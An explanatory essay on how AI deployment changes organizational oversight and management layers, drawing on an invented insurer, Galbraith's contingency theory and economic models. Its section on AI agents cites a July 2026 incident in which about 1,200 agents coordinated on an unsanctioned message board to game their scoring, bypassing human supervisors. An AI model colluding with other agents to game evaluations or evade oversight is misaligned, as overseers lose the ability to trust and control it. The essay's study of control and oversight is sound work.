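# Why deploying AI often adds organizational oversight, and when it removes it

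## What counts as an added layer of oversight

Organizations now use AI systems to settle insurance claims, sort job applications, review software and steer vehicles, work that people used to do under a manager's direction. Some supervisory posts are no longer needed because there are fewer people to supervise, but there is new work for people who check the system's output, handle the cases it cannot settle and answer for its errors. Executives, economists and organization theorists disagree about which effect is larger, in large part because they count different things.

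An invented insurer illustrates the differences. It receives 600,000 claims a year for burst pipes, stolen bicycles and cancelled holidays. Its 400 claims handlers decide about 1,500 claims each, 40 team leaders direct the handlers, and a ten-person quality unit re-examines 12,000 closed files and reports the mistakes it finds. The insurer then installs an AI system that reads each claim, compares it with the policy, and pays or refuses it.

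The system supplies prediction, which means filling in missing information from available data. The insurer does not know whether the bicycle was stolen, so the system estimates the probability from the photographs, the police report and the customer's history. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be, and so which action a prediction should lead to. Before the insurer can act on a 4% probability of fraud, somebody has to weigh the harm of paying a false claim against the harm of accusing an honest customer. The insurer can make that judgment once and write it into the system as a threshold, or leave it to a person in each case.

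Neither the system nor the rules can settle some claims, such as one on a house that changed hands in the week of the storm. These cases, called exceptions, go to a person, and the exception rate is their share of all cases. The rate depends heavily on task uncertainty, the gap between the information a task needs and the information the organization already has. The organization theorist Jay Galbraith made task uncertainty central to his explanation of why organizations are structured as they are. Someone also has to do validation, which means checking whether an AI output is correct, before or after anyone uses it. The most laborious form is per-case review, in which a person approves or rejects each output.

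Insurers mix these designs. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that automation handled 49.7% of German pet insurance claims from start to finish in 2025, and the company's claims systems send uncertain cases to human experts. Allianz chose per-case review for Australian claims over food spoiled during power cuts. Its article *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how seven AI agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud before a claims professional makes every payment decision.

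### Line managers and oversight functions

Line management is the chain of managers who direct the people doing the work. At the invented insurer, it runs from the team leaders up to the head of claims. Span of control is the number of people who report to one manager or rely on one expert for support. Each team leader has a span of ten. An oversight function is a role or unit that checks, evaluates, approves or audits work it does not direct or perform. For example, the insurer's quality unit can report that a handler misread a policy, but it cannot direct that handler's work.

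In the year after the installation, the number of claims doubles because cheap processing lets the insurer sell small policies on phones and luggage. The system settles 90% of the claims. The remaining 120,000 are harder than the average claim used to be, so a handler gets through 1,000 a year instead of 1,500, and the insurer needs 120 handlers. Each team leader still directs ten handlers, so there are 12 team leaders. The quality unit becomes a validation unit and grows from ten people to 15.

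| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided per year | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Claims handlers | 400 | 120 |
| Team leaders | 40 | 12 |
| Oversight staff | 10 | 15 |
| Files rechecked per year | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Oversight staff per 100 handlers | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Oversight staff per 100,000 decisions | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Share of decisions rechecked | 2% | 1.5% |

In one year, one department lost 28 team-leader posts and gained five oversight posts. A visitor would hear about cuts or growth depending on whether they asked only about managers or only about AI governance.

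Real organizations rarely separate the two kinds of post so clearly. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for internal auditors, has long distinguished managers who direct the work from specialists who monitor and challenge them on risk, and both from internal auditors, who answer to the board. Yet its earlier guidance allowed a single team, or even one person, to both direct and monitor. A new text, included in the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), replaced that guidance in July 2026 but has not made oversight staff easier to count. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that its description of the monitoring specialists arguably covers senior management and production supervisors. Differences between firms in the number of oversight staff, when counted by job title, may therefore partly reflect how each firm names its jobs.

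More oversight work does not always lead to a new unit. The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. The board is responsible for the overall use of AI, the compliance and audit functions verify that it is lawful, the data protection officer checks the handling of personal data, and the actuaries control the AI systems in their own field. European insurers already have these functions. They may also appoint an AI officer or create an AI committee, but EIOPA requires neither.

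### Four claims that sound like one

"AI adds oversight" can mean that an organization employs more oversight staff in total. This is true at the insurer, where the number rose from ten to fifteen. Staff records would be evidence against this claim if they showed that the total, including contractors and any checkers employed by the AI vendor, had stayed flat or fallen. If the five extra validators had come from a fraud-audit team that the insurer closed, the total would not have changed.

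A second meaning is more oversight staff per worker. At the insurer, this ratio rises from 2.5 to 12.5 per 100 handlers, mostly because handlers left. If the quality unit had stayed at ten people, the ratio would still have reached 8.3. A rising ratio is therefore weak evidence that the firm has put more into checking, although a flat or falling one would be strong evidence against the claim.

Oversight per decision can fall even when total oversight rises, as it does at the insurer. Its oversight staff grow by 50% but its decisions double, so staff per 100,000 decisions fall from 1.67 to 1.25 and the share of decisions that anyone rechecks falls from 2% to 1.5%. The fall is due entirely to the growth in volume. If claims had stayed at 600,000, fifteen validators would have meant more oversight per decision too. The figures also understate the change, because a handler used to read every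 claim and now no one reads 90% of them. That reading was never oversight, since the handler was doing the work, but it still caught errors. A log of checks can test the claim that oversight per decision has increased. Fewer checks per output, or fewer minutes spent on each output, would refute it even if the number of oversight staff had grown.

The claim that AI adds oversight can also mean that it adds layers. An oversight layer is a further stage of checking or approval, either between a system's output and its effect or above an existing check. The insurer has added none so far. Its decisions still take effect at once, as they did before the AI system, and a unit samples closed files later. Suppose the insurer then requires a handler to confirm every refusal before the letter goes out. If the system refuses 60,000 claims a year and each confirmation takes ten minutes, the new layer takes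 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time posts, out of the handlers' working time. The oversight staff still number fifteen, but the share of decisions that somebody checks rises from 1.5% to more than 6%. Counting posts and counting checks therefore lead to opposite conclusions about oversight per decision. A process map with no more stages than before would be strong evidence against the claim that AI added layers.

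Much oversight happens without anyone reviewing individual decisions before they take effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for falling accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Only the radiologist reviews a report before it takes effect, but the designer and the compliance officer also add oversight, without delaying any reports.

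Legislators can directly require another stage of oversight. A Florida bill would have barred insurers from denying or reducing a claim based solely on an AI output and required a qualified person to make that decision, according to an analysis on the Florida Senate website. It would not have changed the process for claims the AI recommended paying in full. The House passed the bill on March 5, 2026, and it failed in the Senate eight days later, according to BillSponsor's *Florida House Bill 527* (2026).

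### Why managers might disappear instead

There is a serious argument that AI should remove layers of management instead of adding them. If managers exist to gather information and pass it on, software that does this should make them unnecessary. In *The Coming of the New Organization* (1988), the management writer Peter Drucker argued that whole layers of management "neither make decisions nor lead" and serve mainly as relays. But in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, he also recalled that a similar forecast in the 1950s preceded a twenty-year boom in middle management.

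*From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, by Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and the investor Roelof Botha, argues that organizations since the Roman army have used hierarchy to route information because a leader can manage only three to eight people. Block's staff work remotely and leave a record of nearly everything they decide, design and build. An AI system can use those records to keep a current picture of what is under way and what is stuck, which employees can consult without asking a manager. On this view, a company needs no permanent middle management. Block had laid off about 4,000 people, some 40% of its workforce, in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

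A firm with 1,000 workers needs three layers of managers at a span of control of ten, but only two at a span of 32. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives this link formally, showing that if AI reduces the number of layers and the firm keeps its capacity, average spans must widen. The disagreement is over how far they can widen. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models each subordinate as taking up a fraction *c* of a manager's time, so the largest possible span is 1/*c*. AI lowers *c*, but perhaps only to a floor *f*, because some consequential decisions still need a person. Spans then stop growing at 1/*f*. A floor of 2% of the manager's time would cap the span at fifty, and a floor of zero would set no cap. The disagreement therefore depends on the size of the floor, which Farach assumes and does not measure, so the model can't settle it.

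This argument concerns line management. The insurer could lose all its team leaders and still need its validators. Dorsey and Botha keep people for ethical decisions, novel situations and moments when an error could be ruinous. But their argument also extends to validators, because software can check other software. In Allianz's Australian process, one of the seven agents audits the others' work. If automated checks become good enough, validators will be as dispensable as managers who relay information, however we define a layer of oversight.

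Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* takes a middle position, though the consultancy has an interest in selling reorganizations. It accepts that AI removes the relaying work that justified many layers, and expects junior staff to move into verification and exception handling. But it warns that firms that cut layers carelessly will get them back as "shadow approvals", sign-offs that people seek informally and no chart records. The advice rests on what organization theorists call fit, the match between an organization's structure and its tasks, technology and surroundings. Cutting layers suits work in which mistakes are visible and easy to reverse, but is a poor fit for work that legally requires a separate approver.

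### Oversight and control

An organization can have plenty of oversight but little control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition taken from the literature on company boards. The paper places control before or during a system's operation, and oversight after the event or at the level of policy, where it detects failures and arranges remedies. Oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering a control.

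When the insurer's validators find a wrong payment a month late, the money is already gone. By contrast, a line of code that blocks automatic payments above €500 constrains more than a million decisions a year and needs no staff. Hiring ten more validators would increase oversight but not control over any given payment. Lowering the limit to €300 would increase control without adding oversight, at least until the extra exceptions reached the handlers.

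Per-case review formally counts as oversight, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and that an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision. The handler who confirms refusals at the insurer may change the outcome after ten minutes with the file, but probably won't after ten seconds with a summary. In Allianz's Australian process, an AI agent writes the summary for the human decision-maker, whose control depends partly on whether they check the material behind it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

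Not all sources separate oversight from control. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats control as one component of effective oversight, along with knowledge of the system, observation of its actions and timely intervention. The two are better measured separately, oversight by staff, hours and checks, and control by the outcomes that a person or a rule changed or could have changed. The rate at which reviewers overturn the system is ambiguous, since a low rate may mean that the system is usually right or that nobody is checking its output. Planting known errors among the files would help distinguish these explanations.

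### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models can show that rational management may lead to either more or less oversight, and which assumption determines the result. They cannot establish which assumption holds at a given firm. The history of earlier automation has the advantage of covering completed cases over decades, but those machines did much less predicting than present ones.

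Statistical studies of firms cover thousands of cases and are best suited to the claims about total staff and staff per worker. They measure job titles more easily than checks, and their results depend heavily on whether they count oversight staff in total or as a share of the workforce. At the invented insurer, the number of people who direct or check others falls from 50 to 27, while their share of the claims workforce rises from 11% to 18%. Using the same payroll, one researcher could correctly report that management had shrunk, and another that the workforce was more closely supervised.

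Public information about approval stages and exception rates comes mainly from company case studies and from documents that AI developers publish about their own systems. The companies choose what to disclose, as Allianz did with its pet claims. In armed forces, the formal chain of command makes a new approval stage easy to identify, but secrecy often hides how much time anyone spent on it. Control is the hardest for outsiders to observe, because they need a record of who could have stopped a particular action and what those people did. Organizations seldom release such a record until an accident or a lawsuit forces them to.

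## Galbraith, contingency theory and what they predict for AI

Managers receive the problems that nobody below them has the information or authority to settle. Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) uses this observation to explain why organizations with uncertain tasks are structured differently from those with predictable ones. Under his theory, AI can be both a remedy for overloaded managers and a cause of the overload.

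### How exceptions overload a hierarchy

Galbraith took the idea that people can process only so much information from the decision-making researcher Herbert Simon. If an organization understood a task completely in advance, it could plan every step, and the people doing the work would have little to tell each other. The less it knows beforehand, the more they must find out and pass on during the work. A task requires more information when it involves a wider variety of products or more kinds of specialists and machines, or when the organization sets a higher standard of performance.

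Rules take the least effort of any way to coordinate. If the invented insurer has a rule that handlers pay any bicycle claim under €500 that comes with a police report, 400 handlers can act alike without consulting anyone. But a rule covers only situations somebody foresaw. A handler whose claimant sold the house in the week of the storm has to ask the team leader. If the answer also depends on how the underwriting department wrote the policy, the team leader has to pass the question up to the first manager with authority over both departments. This works as long as exceptions are rare, because each manager can handle only so many.

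When exceptions become more common, organizations set goals in place of detailed instructions. The insurer might tell handlers to close each claim within ten days and within a budget, and let them choose the method. Only missed targets then go up the hierarchy. This works only if someone can set sensible targets, which becomes harder as uncertainty grows. Once the targets no longer fit the work, handlers miss more of them, managers fall behind and decisions are delayed. Galbraith listed new products, new markets and new technologies among the events that can cause this.

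### AI as added capacity and as a disturbance

An AI claims system adds to the insurer's capacity to process information. A handler who once asked a team leader whether a roofer's quotation looked high can now compare it with thousands of others in seconds, without asking. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, writes that AI can ease limits on this capacity by sorting incoming cases, suggesting options nobody had considered, condensing long documents and letting managers test a decision against objections. If AI did nothing else, Galbraith's theory would predict fewer referrals and a thinner hierarchy.

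The system is also a new technology, and it makes the insurer's existing targets wrong. Now that it takes the easy claims, every handler would miss the old target of 1,500 a year. The quality unit's targets need changing too. Checking a small sample of closed files works when handlers make mistakes separately, because each mistake does limited harm. A badly set threshold repeats one mistake across thousands of claims, so it has to be noticed quickly, and a yearly sampling quota doesn't measure how quickly mistakes are found. The move into phone and luggage insurance also brings new products and new customers.

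Galbraith's theory does not determine which effect is larger, though economists later built models that quantify the balance. It does suggest that oversight should rise soon after an installation and fall later, because the added capacity lasts while the disturbance should fade as managers work out new targets. The later fall should not be expected if the vendor keeps replacing the model or the firm keeps using its savings to enter new markets. A researcher who counts oversight staff one year after adoption may be measuring the peak.

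### Four remedies

Galbraith described four ways an organization can respond when it has more exceptions than its managers can handle. It can reduce the amount of information its work requires by using slack resources or self-contained tasks, or increase the amount it can process by using vertical information systems or lateral relations.

Creating slack resources means accepting a lower standard of performance. The organization extends deadlines, enlarges budgets or keeps spare stock and staff, so that fewer events count as exceptions. Suppose 30,000 of the insurer's 120,000 difficult claims are for less than €100, and 5% of them are false, averaging €60 each. Paying all 30,000 without inquiry would cost €90,000 a year in false claims. If these claims take the average time to handle, it would also free the time of thirty handlers, whose wages come to many times that sum. Slack removes both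 the work and the need to supervise it. The calculation would be very different if errors had serious consequences, such as a missed tumour.

Galbraith argued that an organization that chooses none of the remedies gets slack by default, in the form of backlogs, overspending or poorer work. An insurer that installs the system without adding checks has accepted whatever errors the system makes, even if nobody decided to.

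Self-contained tasks reduce the need for consultation by giving each unit all the specialists it needs. The insurer could replace its claims, fraud and data departments with units for bicycles, travel and property, each with its own handlers, an investigator and an engineer who can change the thresholds. The bicycle unit could then handle an exception about a stolen bicycle itself. Galbraith objected that this arrangement loses economies of scale, since every unit needs an investigator even if one could have served them all. AI adds another drawback, because the validators would report to the head of the unit whose results they check. The organization chart would show less separate oversight, and the remaining checks would be less independent.

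A vertical information system collects data and brings it to decision makers so that they can revise their plans more often. Past a certain number of exceptions, making a new plan is more efficient than continuing to adjust the old one. If 3,000 storm claims involve the same question about a change of ownership, the insurer should answer it once and write the answer into the system. In 1974, investing in such a system meant paying for clerks and computer time. Galbraith warned that more frequent reports could overload their readers, who might then need assistants or computers to help them decide. The same warning applies to an AI dashboard that shows 500 alerts a day. Another AI system can filter the alerts, but someone then has to check that system's work.

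Lateral relations let departments deal with each other directly, so the people who have the information can make the decision. Galbraith ranked them from a simple conversation up to a permanent dual structure.

| Lateral relation | What it involves | A version for the insurer's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Two managers settle a shared problem themselves | A team leader calls the head engineer about a strange refusal |
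| Liaison role | One person carries questions between two departments | A former handler sits with the engineers |
| Task force | A temporary group works on one problem | Handlers, engineers and lawyers go through the refusals after a storm |
| Team | A standing group deals with a recurring problem | The same departments meet every week about thresholds |
| Integrating role | Someone coordinates departments without authority over their staff | An AI lead brings claims, data and legal staff to a joint decision |
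| Managerial linking role | The coordinator gains formal power, for example over budgets | The AI lead must approve each model update |
| Matrix organization | Some staff report to two managers | Senior validators answer to the head of claims and the head of AI risk |

Many of the AI jobs that firms create look like Galbraith's liaison and integrating roles. An insurer's AI officer would coordinate specialists who already have their own managers. Galbraith's integrators supervised none of the work they coordinated, and their influence came from their expertise and their access to senior executives. An insurer could appoint ten such people without adding a level of line management.

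However, a validator sometimes has to stop the work, whereas an integrator succeeds when departments agree and the work goes ahead. If the AI lead must approve each model update, the insurer has added a layer of oversight without changing the number of managers between a handler and the head of claims.

### Matching structure to the work

Galbraith was trying to unify the research known as contingency theory. Malone's *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (1986) describes it as one of several reactions against earlier writers who looked for universal principles, such as Henri Fayol's rule that each person should have exactly one boss. Contingency theorists asked under what conditions each kind of structure works. Joan Woodward, for example, related structure to a factory's production technology.

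In 1961 Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker published a study of British firms, many of which were trying to enter electronics. In what they called mechanistic firms, each person had a defined task and took instructions from a superior. In organic firms, people redefined their tasks as problems arose and consulted whoever knew most, whatever their rank. Mechanistic structures suited stable conditions, and organic ones suited changing conditions. A firm can probably automate a mechanistic process with few changes, because someone has already written down who decides what. An organic firm has few settled rules to give an AI system, so people have to keep discussing what the system should do.

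*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) applies James Thompson's 1967 account of how tasks depend on one another to AI agents. Two travel insurance claims have pooled interdependence, because each adds to the insurer's results but neither affects the other. Standard rules and checks on a sample of finished files are usually enough oversight for such work. Interdependence is sequential when one step feeds the next, as when one program estimates a repair cost, another orders the repair and a third recovers the money from a second insurer. An early mistake affects the later steps, so it makes sense to check the work at the hand-overs.

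Tasks have reciprocal interdependence when each feeds the others. For example, when several programmers or AI agents change the same software at once, each change can invalidate the last approval. A single checkpoint is therefore of limited use, and the participants have to keep adjusting to one another. Because coordination takes the most effort for reciprocal tasks, a firm that gives such work to AI should expect to need more people in liaison and integrating roles than one that automates travel claims.

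Charles Perrow, also in 1967, classified work by how often exceptions arise and whether people have a known method for solving them. His scheme helps to predict who gains influence from automation. If AI leaves many exceptions that people can solve by a known method, such as tracing an invoice, validators and fraud specialists should gain influence, because Perrow expected technical staff to have most of the discretion in such work. Other work has few exceptions but requires practised judgment, such as valuing antique furniture after a fire, and experienced supervisors have the discretion there. If exceptions are common and no method exists, both groups need discretion and must work closely together. Two firms with the same exception rate could therefore need different kinds of oversight.

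Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared firms making plastics, packaged food and containers. In the more uncertain industries, departments differed more in their goals and time horizons, and successful firms put more effort into integrating them. Galbraith tabulated figures from their research for three successful firms. Integrators made up 22% of managers at the plastics firm, 17% at the food firm and none at the container firm, which had hardly changed its products. Three firms are too few to establish a general ratio, but the pattern supports his theory. It also suggests that an insurer should need more integrators once it has engineers who focus on model versions working alongside claims staff who focus on individual customers.

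Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, unified this literature around the idea of fit, which they called congruence. An organization works best when its capacity to process information matches what its tasks require. Too little capacity makes decisions late or ill-informed, while too much wastes money on meetings and reviews that the work does not need. Contingency theory therefore does not support the idea that more oversight is generally safer or better.

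### Disputes that more data cannot settle

Galbraith's theory assumes that an organization knows what it needs to find out. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, compare this with twenty questions, where each answer brings the player closer to identifying an object. But in many real decisions, managers do not agree on what the question is. Daft and Lengel call this equivocality, meaning that a situation has several conflicting interpretations. New data may not resolve the conflict, and may even add to the confusion.

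The insurer faces both problems. It may be uncertain whether a customer locked a bicycle, and a photograph or a witness may settle that. But if the customer locked it to a rotten fence, the question of whether it was "secured" is equivocal. Claims managers may stress the wording of the policy, while the sales department may stress the customer's trust. An AI system can find every earlier dispute over the word and estimate how a court would rule, but the estimate does not settle whether the insurer should want to win such cases. This disagreement is partly about judgment, but people can also disagree about what kind of problem they have and which department should deal with it.

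Daft and Lengel expect managers to respond differently to uncertainty and equivocality. If staff turnover is rising and nobody knows why, managers can run a survey. If they are considering whether to acquire another company, data cannot settle the question, so they exchange opinions until they share a view of the problem. In an earlier study that Daft and Lengel cite, people preferred to discuss equivocal messages face to face and to put clear ones in writing. Uncertainty and equivocality both tend to be high during rapid technological change. A firm that has just introduced AI probably faces both, because it does not know the system's error rate and has not agreed on what counts as an error. The theory helps to explain why such firms set up committees as well as dashboards.

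This is a problem for Dorsey and Botha's plan to replace middle managers with an AI-maintained picture of the company's work, because two departments can look at the same picture and disagree about what it means. If AI removes most of the uncertainty, a larger share of the questions that still reach managers will be equivocal. Those questions take longer to settle and limit how many people one manager can support.

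An AI system could break a deadlock by recommending one interpretation, but it may bring in priorities that nobody at the firm has discussed. Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama on 20 business decisions with two options each. He compared versions of Llama from before and after alignment, the training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and the commercial models were at least about as rigid. In ranking tasks, alignment also changed how the model prioritized stakeholders. Park argues that firms can't undo these effects with better prompts. His scenarios were artificial. Managers can also reject a recommendation, but they may not notice that it reflects somebody else's judgment.

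### When AI agents are part of the organization

Galbraith wrote about people, and recent work considers how far his ideas apply to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies them almost directly. Like the designer of a firm, the designer of a multi-agent system decides which agent sees which information and how information passes between them, and the best arrangement depends on the task. If the parallel holds, one agent can refer an exception to another instead of to a person, and a designer can build slack, self-contained units and liaison roles in software.

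*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts only part of the analogy. Groups of agents divide up work, coordinate partial results and develop routines, as firms do. But a committee of agents does not make a decision legitimate by deliberating over it, and the paper argues that productive use of agents depends on an interface between their work and accountable people. Agents could then take over most referrals inside a process, with human review points remaining where its results affect customers or the public. The number of reviewers would depend on how many consequential decisions reach those points, and hardly at all on how many agents the firm runs.

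Barres and colleagues are more concerned with whether agents can cope with existing organizations. In their example, an employee must determine colleagues' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of it is contradictory or confidential. An agent can find the right answer and still fail by skipping a required approval or disclosing confidential information.

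Few tests of AI systems cover this kind of difficulty. Barres and colleagues had an AI model classify 522 prominent benchmarks and required a supporting quotation for each positive label. Only 118 (23%) were described as including any of six organizational conditions, such as divided authority or dependence on other people's work. The share was 33% among benchmarks published in 2026. A firm therefore can't rely on a high benchmark score to predict how many exceptions an agent will create once it needs other people's information and permission. These figures don't show that agents are bad at organizational work, since they describe only the tests.

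Agents can also form lateral relations that nobody designed. Barres and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, which led to a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Galbraith saw direct contact as a simple way to relieve overloaded managers. Direct contact among AI agents can also bypass their human supervisors, which gives a firm a reason for oversight that his theory does not include.

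### Which deployments should gain oversight

The contingency theorists did not write about AI oversight, but their arguments imply that some deployments need more of it and others less. If a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, the firm can use slack, which means tolerating the mistake and skipping the check. If a mistake injures someone or can't be undone, the firm has to rely on the other remedies, and two of these, information systems and lateral relations, take staff time.

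| Condition | Less oversight expected | More oversight expected |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Stable products, rules and customers | Frequent changes in products, laws or the AI model |
| Dependence between tasks | Separate cases | Outputs that feed or alter other work |
| Exceptions | Few, or easy to settle with a new rule | Many, with no agreed method |
| Cost of an error | Small, visible and reversible | Large, hidden or permanent |
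| Meaning of a case | Agreed | In dispute between departments |
| Expertise | All in one unit | Spread across units with different goals |

These conditions can have opposite effects on oversight. When a bank screens card payments for fraud, the cases are mostly separate and a wrongly blocked payment is easy to release, but criminals keep changing their methods. The theory predicts that the bank will review few individual payments but have a capable central team that looks for new patterns. Measuring only the review of individual payments would therefore understate the bank's oversight.

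Allianz only partly fits the predictions. It heavily automates its German pet claims, as the theory would suggest for frequent, separate cases. But its Australian food claims seem at least as simple, and a person still makes every payment decision. The Australian process may be too new for managers to know how reliable it is, or Allianz may keep the decision with a person for reasons that have little to do with information.

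### Structure as a choice and as a ceremony

Child (1972), in *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance*, objected that theories of this kind leave out politics. He argued that powerful people within an organization choose its structure, influence its environment and set the standards for judging its performance. Those standards matter for AI because whether the insurer can rely on slack depends on how many wrong refusals its executives decide to accept. Two insurers with the same system and the same claims could have very different amounts of oversight if one chief executive wants the savings and the other needs the support of the head of claims.

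*Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about human nature. One view holds that circumstances determine structure, while strategic choice holds that people are free to shape their organizations. Astley and Van de Ven seek a partial reconciliation, and the contingency theorists had already allowed for one. Tushman and Nadler expected research to identify a set of feasible structures from which an organization could choose. On that view, the task rules out some forms of oversight, and Child's power-holders choose among the rest.

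Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered a more sceptical explanation. Organizations adopt the departments and procedures that society regards as proper because doing so protects them from charges of negligence and attracts money and support, whether or not it improves their work. In one of their examples, once laws, unions and professions treat safety as a field of its own, organizations create safety departments and post No Smoking signs, regardless of enforcement. AI governance units could spread in the same way.

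The theory also predicts that such units will add oversight on the organization chart but have little effect on what the AI system does. Close inspection might reveal that the work does not follow official procedures, so organizations loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Organizations do this by keeping goals vague, leaving the work to professionals and turning inspection into a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since staff acting in good faith often keep the work running by informal means. They expected less ceremony where outsiders can easily evaluate the product. A delivery company, for example, soon finds out whether its routing software works, but few people can judge whether a recruitment system rejected the right applicants.

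DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, identified three pressures that make organizations resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from politics and the need for legitimacy, as when a law requires a person to make the final decision. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, so a firm that does not know how to govern AI might copy a competitor's ethics committee. Normative pressure comes from professions, because auditors and risk managers bring the same training and standards to each employer.

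Legal requirements are hard to assign to one theory. Adding a reviewer to avoid a fine is efficient for an insurer, because the fine is a real cost. The legislators who wrote the requirement may have had good evidence of harm, or they may have wanted to show that they were doing something.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All these theories can explain a new AI oversight unit after the fact. Galbraith's is especially hard to refute, because he held that an organization's need to process information and its capacity to do so always come into balance, if necessary through poorer performance. A defender can therefore say that any firm with little oversight has accepted slack. To test the theory fairly, a researcher would have to measure the exception rate, the pace of change and the damage errors cause before looking at the firm's structure.

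The timing of changes in oversight would help distinguish these explanations. If information needs drive oversight, a validation unit should grow after exceptions increase and shrink when a better model reduces them. If firms want legitimacy, the unit should appear after a new law, a scandal or a competitor's announcement, and it should remain when exceptions fall. If Child is right, oversight should change when a new chief executive or owner takes over, even if the claims and the technology stay the same.

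Meyer and Rowan proposed tracing how particular departments spread while holding economic and technical development constant. A modern version could compare insurers in several countries that use the same vendor's system for the same type of claim. Similar oversight everywhere would support Galbraith. If oversight were uniform within each country but differed between countries, that would point to law, professions or imitation. Large differences between similar insurers in one country would favour strategic choice, particularly if oversight varied with the balance of power among executives. An international group such as Allianz could make some of these comparisons within its own business.

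A claim of decoupling requires evidence about what reviewers do. Planting errors among Allianz's Australian food claims would show whether the claims professionals catch what the AI agents miss. If they caught nothing and the review still continued for years, the need for information would not explain it well. A low catch rate would be weaker evidence of decoupling in a hospital or a nuclear plant, where catching one error in ten years could justify a full-time reviewer.

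To study the rewards for ceremony, Meyer and Rowan also suggested testing whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans included econometric projections. A researcher could run a similar test for AI by showing lenders two descriptions of the same insurer, with identical error rates, and mentioning an AI oversight committee in only one. If lenders offered better terms for that version, it would show that a committee can benefit an insurer financially even if it corrects no outputs.

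## Economic models of cheaper prediction and escalated problems

Economists have built models in which AI can overload a firm's experts, so that it needs more of them, or relieve them, so that it needs far fewer. The outcome depends on quantities the firm could try to measure, such as how many problems workers pass to the experts and how long it takes to check a machine's work.

### Why prediction needs judgment

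Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, argue that cheaper prediction generally makes judgment more valuable. In their model, a decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known result and a risky action whose result depends on the situation. The decision maker uses prediction to identify the situation and judgment, which takes time, to work out what the risky action would be worth in it.

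Suppose the insurer can either inspect a damaged roof before paying, which is worth 10 to it, or pay at once. Roof claims come in two kinds, which make up 60% and 40% of the total. For each kind, paying at once is equally likely to be worth 14, because it saves an inspection and pleases the customer, or 0, because builders inflate their bills. Nobody knows which value applies to a given kind until someone thinks it through.

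If the AI system identifies the kind of claim but nobody has exercised judgment, paying at once is worth 7 on average, less than an inspection is worth, so the insurer inspects every roof and the prediction adds nothing. If staff have exercised judgment but cannot tell the claims apart, they pay at once only when that is the better choice for both kinds, because paying everyone when it is better for just one kind is worth 8.4 at most. There is a one in four chance that it is better for both, which makes the average value 11. With both prediction and judgment, the insurer pays at once whenever that is better for the particular claim, and the average is 12. Leaving aside the time it takes, judgment adds 1 without prediction and 2 with it.

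The argument fails at both extremes. If judgment is so slow that nobody would bother with it even after a prediction, a better prediction changes nothing. If judgment is nearly effortless, people will think through every possibility anyway, and making it even easier reduces the value of prediction.

### Rules made in advance and decisions made case by case

Judgment can become more valuable without more people exercising it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb note that full automation requires someone to specify the right action for every prediction the system might make. If nobody can, a person still has to decide case by case. The same software can automate a decision in one job and leave it with a person in another. For example, Google's Smart Reply suggests three answers to an email. An executive assistant who drafts answers for a manager to approve loses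 that task to the software, but a receptionist who uses the suggestions still decides what to send.

Agrawal and colleagues order situations from common to rare to show which decisions stay with people. Common situations, such as a cracked phone screen, arise so often that the firm knows what to do and can program a machine to do it. Machines can also handle the rarest situations, because if nobody can predict a situation well enough to improve on a default action, software can apply the default as well as a person can. People handle the situations in between, which a system can recognize but for which nobody has written a rule. Better prediction adds rarer situations to this middle group, while new rules remove the more common ones, so the demand for human judgment depends on which happens faster.

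The reasoning about rare cases depends on having a safe default. An insurer can usually fall back on a full investigation, but a hospital or an air traffic controller may have no safe default and might well want a person available for those cases.

Writing judgment into a system also centralizes it. Before the AI system, each of the insurer's 400 handlers had some say in how suspicious a claim had to look to be refused. Now the few people who set the threshold decide for more than a million claims a year. The handlers have lost that discretion even if the firm has also removed the managers above them. When people still judge each case individually, the decision can stay with someone close to the case, although it may move to a different profession. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether radiologists will still judge when a suspicious scan justifies a biopsy, or whether another doctor later in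 the patient's care will. In war, the equivalent question is which strikes a commander can authorize by a rule and which need a separate decision.

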